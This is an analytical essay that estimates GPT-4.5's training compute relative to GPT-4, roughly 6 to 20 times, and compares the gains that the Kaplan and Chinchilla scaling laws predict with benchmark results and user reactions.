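# Did GPT-4.5 improve as much as its extra training compute predicted?

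## GPT-4.5 and the question of its expected gains

The American company OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a large language model, on 27 February 2025. Large language models write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) placed it in a line with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, models that improved mainly because the company trained them with the same basic method on more text and with more computation. It was the largest model OpenAI had released, and outside estimates put its training computation at about ten times GPT-4's. OpenAI already had another line of models, including o1 and o3-mini, that wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering, but GPT-4.5 answered straight away.

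Earlier increases in computation had produced large improvements, and on the day GPT-4.5 was released people began arguing about whether its increase had produced as much. A shortfall would weaken the case for training ever larger models. That case already faced problems, and Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) listed enormous costs, a shrinking supply of good text and diminishing returns.

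OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a "research preview", first to developers and to subscribers to the $200-a-month version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* lists prices of $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Those prices were 15 to 30 times what OpenAI charged for GPT-4o, its everyday model at the time. GPT-4o was probably much smaller than GPT-4. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) estimates from its speed and price that it had about an eighth as many parameters, though this could be off by a factor of two. OpenAI warned at GPT-4.5's launch that it might not keep such an expensive model available to developers. Within seven weeks it announced that it would end their access, in a notice reproduced in a thread on its developer forum, *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from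 the API on 2025-07-14* (2025). ChatGPT users kept the model until late June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Legacy model access for Enterprise and Edu users*.

Reactions to the release varied widely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had lowered expectations by writing that the model "won't crush benchmarks" (standard tests for AI models). Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reports that remark and quotes Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic, who called the model "a nothing burger". The safety report that OpenAI (2025) published with the model at first contained the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", which the company deleted within hours. A newsletter review, Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, found no clear jump in measured capabilities and said the model took the experience of using these models from great to really great, after GPT-4 had taken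 it from okay to good. Aaron Levie, whose company Box had tested the model, told Axios that it was about 20% better at extracting the right information from very large datasets and that he saw no diminishing returns yet. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, at first thought the step from GPT-4 was roughly similar to the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. In *On GPT-4.5*, the blogger thezvi collected his reaction and dozens more, several of them full of praise for the model's writing.

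### Training, and how to count it

A language model is a neural network, in practice a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts little by little. In pretraining, the first stage and for GPT-4.5 by far the largest, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The loss is the average error of these predictions, so lower is better. The error for a single token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. It is 0.69 if that probability was 1/2, about 3 if it was 1/20, and zero if it was 1.

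Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into a product. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI says it used supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning from human feedback (rewarding the kind of answer that human raters prefer) and some new techniques that use data derived from smaller models. A reasoning model, such as o1, gets more reinforcement learning, which trains it by trial and error to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI sold access only to the post-trained GPT-4.5, so every outside test measures the combined effect of pretraining and post-training.

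Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. The count usually covers only the final training run, and including the experiments before it can change how models compare. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses the usual count in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, but adds that GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 if the experiments are included.

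Companies rarely publish the figure, but a simple rule gives a fair estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's method page *Estimation* explains where the six comes from. To predict one token, the network does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or two operations. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, or four more. Only "active" parameters count because many large models are mixtures of experts, which hold several sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. The others do no arithmetic for that token.

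GPT-4 is a good example, though OpenAI has never confirmed its numbers. They come from Patel and Wong's paywalled report, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023), which soon leaked. According to The Decoder's summary, *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), the model has about 1.8 trillion parameters, including 16 experts of about 111 billion each, and uses two experts for each token. Those two experts have 222 billion parameters, and the parts that every token passes through bring the active total to a reported 280 billion. The training text was about 13 trillion tokens. From these figures, the essayist tmychow calculates in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* that training took 6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion, or about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

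The hardware gives a second estimate of GPT-4's training compute. The model was reportedly trained for three months on 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, each capable of 312 trillion operations a second and used at about a third of that capacity. This also gives a total of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, but the agreement is weak confirmation because both sets of figures probably come from the same leak. Epoch AI cites its own GPT-4 estimate as an example of its "speculative" grade, the lowest of three, which nominally allows for an error of about thirtyfold in either direction.

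### The tests

Most of the evidence about how much GPT-4.5 improved comes from six benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school history to professional law. SimpleQA, which OpenAI made, consists of short factual questions with one right answer each, which models often get wrong. Both mainly test knowledge. MMLU's drawback is that strong models already score near the top. Karpathy, in a comment that thezvi quotes, said MMLU had been useful for a few years "but that's long over".

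MATH Level 5 is the hardest of five levels in a collection of problems from American school mathematics competitions. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a harder contest for students who did well in an earlier round, and has 15 problems with whole-number answers. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, checked by humans, and the model must fix each one so that the code passes hidden tests. These three benchmarks mainly test reasoning, because the model has to get a series of steps right and recalling a fact is seldom enough.

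GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written so that specialists tend to answer correctly and clever non-specialists tend to fail, even with a search engine. It tests both knowledge and reasoning, because a model needs specialist facts and has to reason from them to an answer. This is why Interconnects can call it a knowledge evaluation and also observe that reasoning models excel at it.

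The division matters because a model can be strong in one ability and weak in the other. In OpenAI's own results, the small reasoning model o3-mini solves 87.3% of the problems from the 2024 AIME but answers only 15% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. This fits OpenAI's account of its two lines of models, in which more pretraining gives a model a fuller and more accurate picture of the world, and reasoning training lets it handle complex scientific and logical problems. On that account, the effect of GPT-4.5's extra compute should appear first on the knowledge tests.

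### Three meanings of "on trend"

People who say that GPT-4.5 was, or was not, on trend may be talking about its loss, its benchmark scores or its usefulness.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to earlier training runs, that predicts a model's loss, or prediction error, from its compute, size and training data. A model is on trend in this sense if its loss matches the prediction. Kahn's article describes the laws as saying that capabilities improve in direct proportion to size, data and compute, but the formulas predict only loss. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, seems to have had loss in mind in a launch-day interview, Kantrowitz's *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen* (2025). Asked whether returns were tailing off, he said that OpenAI was "seeing the same returns" and that the model was where projections from all its earlier models had put it, but he gave no numbers. In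 a later OpenAI video, partly transcribed in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, staff say that their best yardstick is loss on the company's own internal code, which the model cannot have memorised because it is not on the internet. This is a sensible yardstick, but outsiders cannot check it.

Benchmark scores are easier to check. One can plot the scores of many models against their training compute, fit a curve (usually S-shaped, since no score can pass 100%), and read off how many points a tenfold increase in compute has tended to add. GPT-4.5 is on trend if it gained about that much. According to Epoch AI, such predictions can work within a family of models that differ only in scale. Scores also rise with compute across families that use different data and training methods, but much less regularly.

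GPT-4.5 can also be judged by whether its usefulness to people grew as much as it had in earlier steps. OpenAI concedes that academic benchmarks "don't always reflect real-world usefulness", but usefulness has no agreed unit. One possible measure is how often people prefer one model's answers to another's. OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o in 57% to 63% of cases, depending on the kind of question. The podcaster Nathan Labenz, quoted by thezvi, pointed out that GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by only about 70 to 30. Karpathy showed the public pairs of answers from an older model and GPT-4.5, and in four cases out of five the majority picked the older model's answer.

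Such comparisons also depend heavily on the other model. tmychow thinks the disappointment came mostly from OpenAI having released many models in the two years after GPT-4, so that users compared GPT-4.5 with a much-improved GPT-4o or with o1. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, took o1's lead on most problems to mean that pretraining "isn't the optimal place to spend compute in 2025", Axios reports. That could be true even if pretraining had improved GPT-4.5 as much as the trend predicted.

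A model's loss can fall as much as predicted while its usefulness barely improves. Suppose a firm trains a model on ten times the compute of its last one, and its scaling law correctly predicts that the loss will fall by 0.10. The two models predict 49 of every 50 tokens equally well. The fiftieth is an obscure fact, such as the surname of a small town's mayor. The old model gave the right token one chance in 3,000, a loss of 8, and the new one gives it one chance in 20, a loss of 3. That fall of 5 on one token in 50 averages out to the predicted 0.10. But a customer who asks for the mayor still gets the wrong name about nineteen times in twenty, and the new model is no better at the customer's other work, writing letters and summaries. If the firm's previous tenfold increase in compute had turned a model that garbled letters into one that wrote them well, the new model's gain in usefulness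 would be far smaller than the last one's.

Real gains are unlikely to be so lopsided. One speaker in OpenAI's video attributes more common sense and a better grasp of nuance to the "few extra bits" of improvement in loss, though the same video describes the link between loss and intelligence as intangible and mysterious. Models can also become more useful without getting larger. tmychow notes that the leading models of mid-2024 matched or beat GPT-4 at a quarter to an eighth of its size, and credits better data and post-training.

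Some of the disagreement over GPT-4.5 therefore comes from people measuring different things. Lockwood calls the model "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws", saying in part that nobody cared about it when it came out. Chen called it proof that scaling continues, saying that it matched OpenAI's projections. Both could have their facts right, because customers' indifference is evidence about the model's usefulness but little evidence about its loss.

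## How much more compute GPT-4.5 used than GPT-4

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. Its safety report for the model says that GPT-4.5 "scales pre-training further" but gives no number. According to the newsletter article *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, OpenAI also withheld the parameter count, architecture and training data. Without these details, outsiders cannot calculate the compute with the formula of six operations per active parameter per token. They have to estimate it from evidence about the chips and remarks by people who know OpenAI.

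A rough estimate of the ratio of GPT-4.5's training compute to GPT-4's is enough for predicting the gain in test scores. Scores tend to rise by a similar amount each time compute grows tenfold, so the expected gain depends on the logarithm of that ratio. On a test where a tenfold increase usually adds 10 points, a threefold increase should add about 5 points and a thirtyfold increase about 15. Getting the ratio wrong by 20% would change the prediction by less than a point, but mistaking a threefold increase for a tenfold one would double the predicted gain.

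The increase in compute covers only the final training run. It excludes the earlier "very large de-risking runs" that OpenAI staff mention in a later video about GPT-4.5's pretraining, as well as the compute that smaller models used to produce some of the training data. Including or excluding post-training makes little difference. According to Epoch AI's article on GPT-5's training compute, most language models before the reasoning models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, and Epoch assumes the same ratio for GPT-4.5.

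### GPT-4's compute

Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ and calls the figure a rough estimate, for which it had much less information than for most other models. Epoch AI reached it from the training hardware and the length of the run. This method multiplies four quantities:

training compute ≈ chips × running time × peak speed of one chip × utilisation

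Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical utilisation for large runs.

The GPT-4 estimate uses leaked hardware figures. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives a run length of 90 to 100 days. The exact number matters little, because 90 days would give 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 100 days about 2.2 × 10²⁵. Epoch's interval is much wider, which is appropriate because the whole calculation depends on secondhand reports.

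Epoch has also graded its confidence in the GPT-4 estimate inconsistently. Its method page uses GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" estimate, while its 2026 table of models marks the same number "Likely", which allows for a tenfold error in either direction. The interval of 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ is narrower than either grade suggests, but it is the best of the three to use because Epoch calculated it specifically for GPT-4, and the grades are broad categories.

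### Chips and days

The most useful evidence for GPT-4.5 is Epoch AI's analysis of how OpenAI spent its computing budget in 2024. To estimate the cost of the final training run in dollars, Epoch used the number of chips and the number of days, because it had more evidence about those than about FLOP. It estimated that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that followed the A100, for 90 to 165 days. Both ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

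The cluster is Microsoft's data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. Epoch judged its size from satellite images and a third party's estimate. Epoch thinks the run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September.

Converting chips and days into FLOP also requires the chips' peak speed and utilisation. An H100's peak speed is 989 trillion operations a second (989 teraFLOP/s) with 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training. A utilisation of 40% is a reasonable assumption because it is the middle of Epoch's typical range and agrees with what developers have achieved on the same chips. Epoch records 38% to 41% for Meta's largest Llama 3 model and 41% to 42% for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B.

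At 40% utilisation, one H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, or 3.4 × 10¹⁹ a day. The smallest combination of chips and training time, 40,000 chips for 90 days, comes to 3.6 million chip-days and 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest, 100,000 chips for 165 days, comes to 16.5 million chip-days and 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table compares these two combinations, and three in between, with GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

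| H100 chips | Days | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 90 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 6 |
| 40,000 | 165 | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 11 |
| 63,000 | 122 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 12 |
| 100,000 | 90 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 15 |
| 100,000 | 165 | 5.6 × 10²⁶ | 27 |

The middle row uses the geometric midpoint of each pair, which is the square root of the product of the low and high values. This is the natural midpoint when an estimate could be wrong by some factor in either direction.

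A range of 6 to 27 times GPT-4's compute is wider than Epoch's inputs justify. The low end assumes that cluster size and training time are both at Epoch's 10th percentiles. If the two are independent, the chance that both fall below those values is 1 in 100. The chance that both exceed their 90th percentiles, as the high end assumes, is equally small.

The limits for the cluster lie a factor of 1.58 above and below its midpoint, and those for the duration a factor of 1.35. The table multiplies these factors to get 2.14, which gives a range of 6 to 27 times GPT-4 around a midpoint of 12. Treating the two uncertainties as independent gives a fairer range. The natural logarithms of the factors are 0.46 and 0.30, and the square root of the sum of their squares is 0.55, or a factor of 1.73. The range with an 80% chance of holding the true value is then about 1.5 × 10²⁶ to 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 7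 to 22 times GPT-4.

Even this range may be too wide. If OpenAI planned the run around a set amount of training, a larger cluster would have finished sooner, so more chips would tend to mean fewer days.

GPT-4.5 may not have been trained only at the Goodyear site. In the video on its pretraining, Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that no single cluster had enough compute and that the company had to train across several. He may have meant the three buildings reportedly at Goodyear, but if he meant other sites as well, an estimate based on Goodyear alone could be too low. But Transformer describes training across several clusters as less efficient, which would mean utilisation below 40%. If GPT-4.5 achieved only the one-third utilisation reported for GPT-4, the midpoint of the estimate would fall from 12 times GPT-4's compute to about 10 times.

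Uncertainty about GPT-4's compute is a larger source of error than any of this. Assuming GPT-4.5 used exactly 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it used 32 times as much compute as GPT-4 if GPT-4 was at the bottom of Epoch's interval, and 6 times as much if GPT-4 was at the top. Including this uncertainty with the others, and allowing utilisation to range from 30% to 50%, widens the 80% range for the ratio to roughly 5 to 30.

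A cruder check gives a similar answer. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that an H100 is about three times as good as an A100. At that ratio, using ten times GPT-4's compute in the same number of days would have taken about 83,000 H100s, which is within Epoch's range for the cluster. A hundredfold increase, the usual step between whole GPT generations, would have taken more than 800,000 H100s. Josh You estimates that OpenAI had only about 500,000 AI chips of all kinds at the start of 2025, so GPT-4.5's training compute cannot have been a full generation's step up from GPT-4's.

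Several other estimates use the same kind of calculation. One from an online discussion is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 14 times GPT-4's training compute, on the assumption that 100,000 H100s ran for three months at 40% utilisation. It is close to Epoch's midpoint because it is based on reports about the same site and the same rule of thumb for utilisation.

Cost estimates have the same weakness as evidence. Epoch AI uses $200 million as an illustrative figure for GPT-4.5's pretraining, but says in a note that the true cost was probably a little below the roughly $500 million xAI spent on Grok 4. At Epoch's general price of $2 per chip-hour, $200 million buys about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million about 3.6 × 10²⁶, or 7 and 17 times GPT-4's compute. But in its analysis of the 2024 budget, Epoch calculated GPT-4.5's cost from the number of chips and days of training, so converting such a cost back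 into FLOP probably just recovers the original guess about the hardware.

### If OpenAI trained in lower precision

The figures above assume that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in BF16, a 16-bit number format. H100s can also use FP8, an 8-bit format that is less precise but lets the chip do about twice as many operations per second. The A100s that OpenAI used for GPT-4 don't support FP8. In the launch presentation for GPT-4.5, OpenAI staff mentioned training in lower precision, so the company may have used FP8.

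If the whole run used FP8 and still reached 40% of the chips' higher peak speed, every figure in the table would double. The midpoint would become 5.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 25 times GPT-4, and the online estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ would become 6 × 10²⁶, or nearly 29 times. A full doubling is unlikely because developers who train in FP8 usually keep the calculations most sensitive to rounding in a more precise format. With faster arithmetic, chips also spend more of their time waiting for data, which lowers their utilisation.

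Epoch AI counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally in its database. This makes sense for predicting how much GPT-4.5 should have improved, because the compute estimate from parameters and tokens is the same whatever the number format. If FP8 let OpenAI put twice as much text through the same network, the model did receive twice as much training, apart from any harm done by rounding. Hardware comparisons can reasonably follow a different convention. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) uses the 16-bit speed of recent data centres when comparing them with the system that trained GPT-4, to match GPT-4's conditions.

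### The tenfold figure

People with knowledge of OpenAI have said that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4. Tootoonchian said in a video that the company needed several clusters because it was "aiming for another 10x jump". Staff in the same video said that OpenAI's convention was to increase compute a hundredfold for each whole GPT number, which makes half a number tenfold. Karpathy gave the same rule for half a number when he wrote about the release. He had left OpenAI about a year earlier, probably before the run began, so his account is better evidence for the convention than for what happened in this run.

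These remarks describe the ratio directly, so they don't depend on the leaked figures for GPT-4. OpenAI's staff also know both totals, which nobody outside the company does. But the remarks are imprecise. "Aiming for" describes a target, and a naming convention is weak evidence about any particular model. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at the model that would have been called GPT-5. If so, OpenAI may have chosen the half-step name only after seeing the result.

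OpenAI might also have been counting effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better training methods. If its methods had become three times as efficient since GPT-4, a tenfold increase in effective compute would have taken only about 3.3 times as many operations, or 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The hardware evidence makes so small a run hard to believe. Epoch's 10th-percentile estimates are 40,000 H100s for the size of the cluster and 90 days for the length of the run. At 40% utilisation, 40,000 H100s would have finished a run of 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in just 51 days, and finishing it in 90 days would have taken only 23,000 H100s.

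Other sources for the tenfold figure are less direct. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* suggests "possibly 10x more" computation, but bases this on OpenAI's general remark that each new order of magnitude of compute brings new capabilities. The same sentence compares GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, whose training compute OpenAI has not disclosed either.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suggested that a tenfold increase could have come from using five times the parameters and twice the training data. He warned that his figures were not based on leaked information and needed large error bars. He also started from existing estimates of about a tenfold increase, so his breakdown cannot confirm them.

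Lambert's numbers are also not quite consistent with each other. He guessed that GPT-4.5 had 5 to 7 trillion parameters, with about 600 billion active for each token. Only the active parameters count towards compute. With twice GPT-4's reported 13 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × 600 billion × 26 trillion, or 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is between four and five times GPT-4's compute. To reach tenfold with twice the data, GPT-4.5 would have needed about 1.4 trillion active parameters, five times the 280 billion reported for GPT-4. The breakdown is a useful illustration of how parameters and data multiply, but I would give it no weight as an estimate.

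GPT-4.5's price is evidence that it is larger than GPT-4, since models with more active parameters are more expensive to run. GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, two and a half times the $30 and $60 that Lambert's article gives for the standard version of GPT-4. But the ratio of prices could be well above or below the ratio of sizes, because chips had improved between the two releases and OpenAI chooses its own profit margin.

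### Epoch AI's two entries for GPT-4.5

Epoch has also published two figures for GPT-4.5's training compute in FLOP, and they differ by a factor of six. The more recent, in a 2026 table of models, is 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 18 times the 2.1 × 10²⁵ listed for GPT-4. Epoch doesn't show how it calculated the figure in the table, but it is consistent with the hardware evidence, since 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would take 111 days to reach it. Epoch marks the figure "Likely", a grade that allows for a tenfold error either way. Taken literally, that would put GPT-4.5 anywhere from 2 to 180 times GPT-4.

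A training run of this size was feasible at the time. The same Epoch table lists Grok 3, which xAI announced ten days before GPT-4.5 came out, at 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The older figure is 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times GPT-4's compute. It appears in a survey of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI apparently obtained it by benchmark imputation, which means working backwards from a model's test scores to the compute such scores usually require. That can be a sensible way to fill a gap in a database, but an estimate derived from GPT-4.5's scores cannot show whether those scores matched its compute.

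Suppose the extra compute had been entirely wasted and GPT-4.5 had scored exactly as well as GPT-4. Imputation would then have given it about the compute of an older model with those scores. Its scores would have looked on trend for that figure, and the comparison would not have revealed the waste. Epoch AI tells users of its database to leave imputed figures out of any analysis of how benchmark scores relate to compute.

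Epoch itself may have doubted the low figure. The survey's note on Claude Opus 4 groups GPT-4.5 with Grok 3 as "next-generation" in compute scale, although the survey's estimate for Grok 3 was seven times its figure for GPT-4.5. The hardware evidence also suggests the figure is too low, since even 40,000 H100s would have done 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 47 days.

### The range to use

Most of these estimates are not independent. Epoch's hardware range, the online calculation, the costs and probably Epoch's current entry all draw on similar evidence about OpenAI's chips and the length of the training run. Lambert's breakdown, the newsletter's "possibly 10x" and Karpathy's rule are all based on what OpenAI has said or on estimates already in circulation. There are therefore two largely separate kinds of evidence: the hardware, which suggests about 12 times GPT-4's compute, and statements by OpenAI's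 staff, which suggest about 10 times.

The best single estimate is that GPT-4.5 used 10 times as much training compute as GPT-4. The difference between 10 and 12 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the hardware estimate, and the staff's remarks don't depend on a figure for GPT-4's compute, which is the weakest number in that estimate.

A reasonable range for GPT-4.5's training compute is 6 to 20 times GPT-4's. The hardware evidence alone allows roughly 5 to 30 times, but people who knew that the true increase was fivefold or thirtyfold would probably not have called it "10x". The limits of the narrower range are a judgement. If GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the range for GPT-4.5 is about 1.3 × 10²⁶ to 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch's current figure is near the top of this range, while the imputed figure and the midpoint with a full doubling from FP8 fall outside it. On a test where tenfold compute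 usually adds 10 points, the expected gain is about 8 points for a sixfold increase and about 13 for a twentyfold increase.

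## What scaling laws predict for tenfold compute

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, and the two best-known ones give different predictions for a tenfold increase in compute. For an increase from GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 2.1 × 10²⁶, a law published in 2020 predicts that loss will fall by about 11%, and one published in 2022 predicts a fall of about 2%. The smaller figure is much more credible at this scale. Most of the loss that remains at this scale is probably loss that no model could remove, so a 2% fall in total loss would be a larger percentage fall in the part that can be reduced.

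### The 2020 law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a large number of transformers, the type of neural network behind the GPT models. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters. When they divided the compute well between model size and training time, the loss followed a simple curve:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ is a fitted constant of about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the compute at which the formula gives a loss of 1. C₀ is about 1,275 times GPT-4's compute, so the predicted loss for GPT-4 is 1,275^0.05, or 1.43. With ten times as much compute, the predicted loss is 127.5^0.05, or 1.27, which is 10.9% lower. Any tenfold increase in compute lowers the predicted loss by the same percentage, because it multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.891.

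The formula can't hold at every scale. It implies that enough compute would bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, but real text is partly unpredictable. For example, no model can predict with certainty which name a novelist will give the next character.

Kaplan's team knew this and tried to work out where their law would fail. Their recipe for efficient training increased the amount of text only slowly, and a separate law of theirs gave the lowest loss possible with a given amount of text. The two laws contradict each other beyond about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, where the loss is about 1.7. They thought this loss might be roughly the unpredictability of language itself. They expected their law to break down at or before that point, though they warned that its position could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. GPT-4 used about 24 times as much compute as that, and the formula gives it a loss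 of 1.43, well below 1.7. The prediction of 11% therefore comes from a range in which they didn't expect the law to hold.

### The 2022 law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a formula with a floor. At DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, they trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens of text. People usually call the result the Chinchilla law, after the model that the team built to test it:

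L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited training data. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training data. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The loss above the floor, L − E, is called the reducible loss.

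To get a prediction from compute alone, one has to decide how to split it between parameters and text. Compute is about 6 × N × D, so a larger model leaves less for text. The split that gives the lowest loss is

N = G × (C/6)^a, with a = β/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β))

For GPT-4's compute, this gives 163 billion parameters and 21 trillion tokens. The size term is 0.063 and the text term is 0.076, so the loss is 1.69 + 0.063 + 0.076, or 1.829. With ten times the compute, the best split is 462 billion parameters and 76 trillion tokens. Both terms are multiplied by 10^(−αβ/(α + β)), or 0.70, so they add up to 0.097 and the loss is 1.787.

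The reducible loss falls by 30%, but the total loss falls by only 2.3%. The average probability (geometric mean) that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 16.1% to 16.7%.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original paper's data points from the colours of dots in one of its charts, and found that the published formula fitted them badly for two reasons. First, the fitted value of β was 0.2849, and rounding it to 0.28 inflates the text term by about 13% for a typical run. Second, the fitting program averaged the errors instead of adding them up, so it stopped before finding the best fit. The original team confirmed this. The refitted values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

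| Formula | Loss at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Loss at 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Fall in total loss | Fall in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 1.430 | 1.274 | 10.9% | (no floor) |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.829 | 1.787 | 2.3% | 30% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.822 | 1.784 | 2.1% | 30% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, refitted | 1.900 | 1.872 | 1.5% | 34% |

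Only the size of the fall in these losses matters here. The level of the loss depends on the text and on how a company splits it into tokens, and OpenAI's choices differ from both teams', so these figures are not estimates of the losses that OpenAI measured.

Uncertainty about GPT-4.5's compute changes the prediction somewhat. With the refitted values, a sixfold increase lowers the total loss by 1.2% and a twentyfold increase lowers it by 1.8%. Uncertainty about the floor is a bigger problem. The floor's standard error in the refit is 0.03, about as large as the whole predicted fall of 0.028, and the old and new estimates of the floor differ by 0.12. A statement such as "a third of the reducible loss has gone" is therefore imprecise, because it depends on the floor.

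### Why the two laws disagree

The laws' predictions are much closer at the scale of the original experiments. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the refitted Chinchilla formula gives a loss of 2.93, of which 1.11 is reducible. Ten times the compute removes a third of the reducible loss, which lowers the total by 13%, close to Kaplan's 11%. At GPT-4's compute, only 0.083 of the loss is reducible, about 4% of the total, so removing a third of it lowers the total by only about 1.5%. A curve without a floor, like Kaplan's, can fit small models well and still predict poorly for a model trained with a million times more compute.

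Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace the disagreement to the missing floor, the small size of Kaplan's models and the way his team counted parameters. Kaplan's team did not count the embeddings, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. Embeddings are a negligible share of the parameters in a large model, but they can be half in a model with about 20 million. Pearce and Song used the refitted Chinchilla formula to simulate 20 models in Kaplan's range of sizes and counted their parameters as he had. They roughly reproduced his results, including his advice to spend most new compute on larger models.

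Hoffmann's team had instead blamed that advice on Kaplan's learning-rate schedule, which sets how the adjustments to the network shrink during training. But *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) points out that the team had shown only that a badly matched schedule raises the loss, not that it changes the best way to scale. When Pearce and Song trained some tiny models to check, the schedule mattered much less than the way of counting.

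This is good reason to prefer the Chinchilla formula, and researchers still use its fitting method widely, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026). But using it here also means extrapolating far beyond its data. GPT-4 used 7,000 times the largest compute budget in Hoffmann's fixed-budget experiments, and about 36 times as much compute as Chinchilla itself. *Skaling* (2026), which compares the formula with a newer one, finds errors three to seven times as large on runs far outside the fitted range as on runs within it. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed some curvature in the relation between compute and loss, which their formula leaves out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating any such law as a "local empirical model", since different experimental conditions give different slopes.

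Hoffmann's team fitted the formula to models that use all their parameters for every token, while GPT-4 was reportedly a mixture of experts, which uses only some of them. The predicted fall of 1.5% to 2.3% for GPT-4.5 is therefore best treated as a rough estimate. The true figure could plausibly be 1% or 3%, but 11% would be surprising.

### If the text does not grow

The Chinchilla formula assumes that new compute comes with new text. Hoffmann's team found similar results on web pages and on computer code, but expected them to hold only if the model is trained on each text no more than once. Their rule is to increase parameters and text in equal proportion, so tenfold compute requires about 3.2 times as much of each. GPT-4's reported 13 trillion tokens would become about 41 trillion.

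Suppose OpenAI had no more text than before and put all the extra compute into a model with ten times as many parameters. If the earlier model had the best split between size and text under the refitted formula, the size term would fall from 0.042 to 0.019 and the text term would stay at 0.040. The reducible loss would fall by 28%, compared with 34% if both model size and text grew. Balanced growth would achieve the same 28% with 6.4 times the compute, so about a third of the compute would be wasted, as measured by loss.

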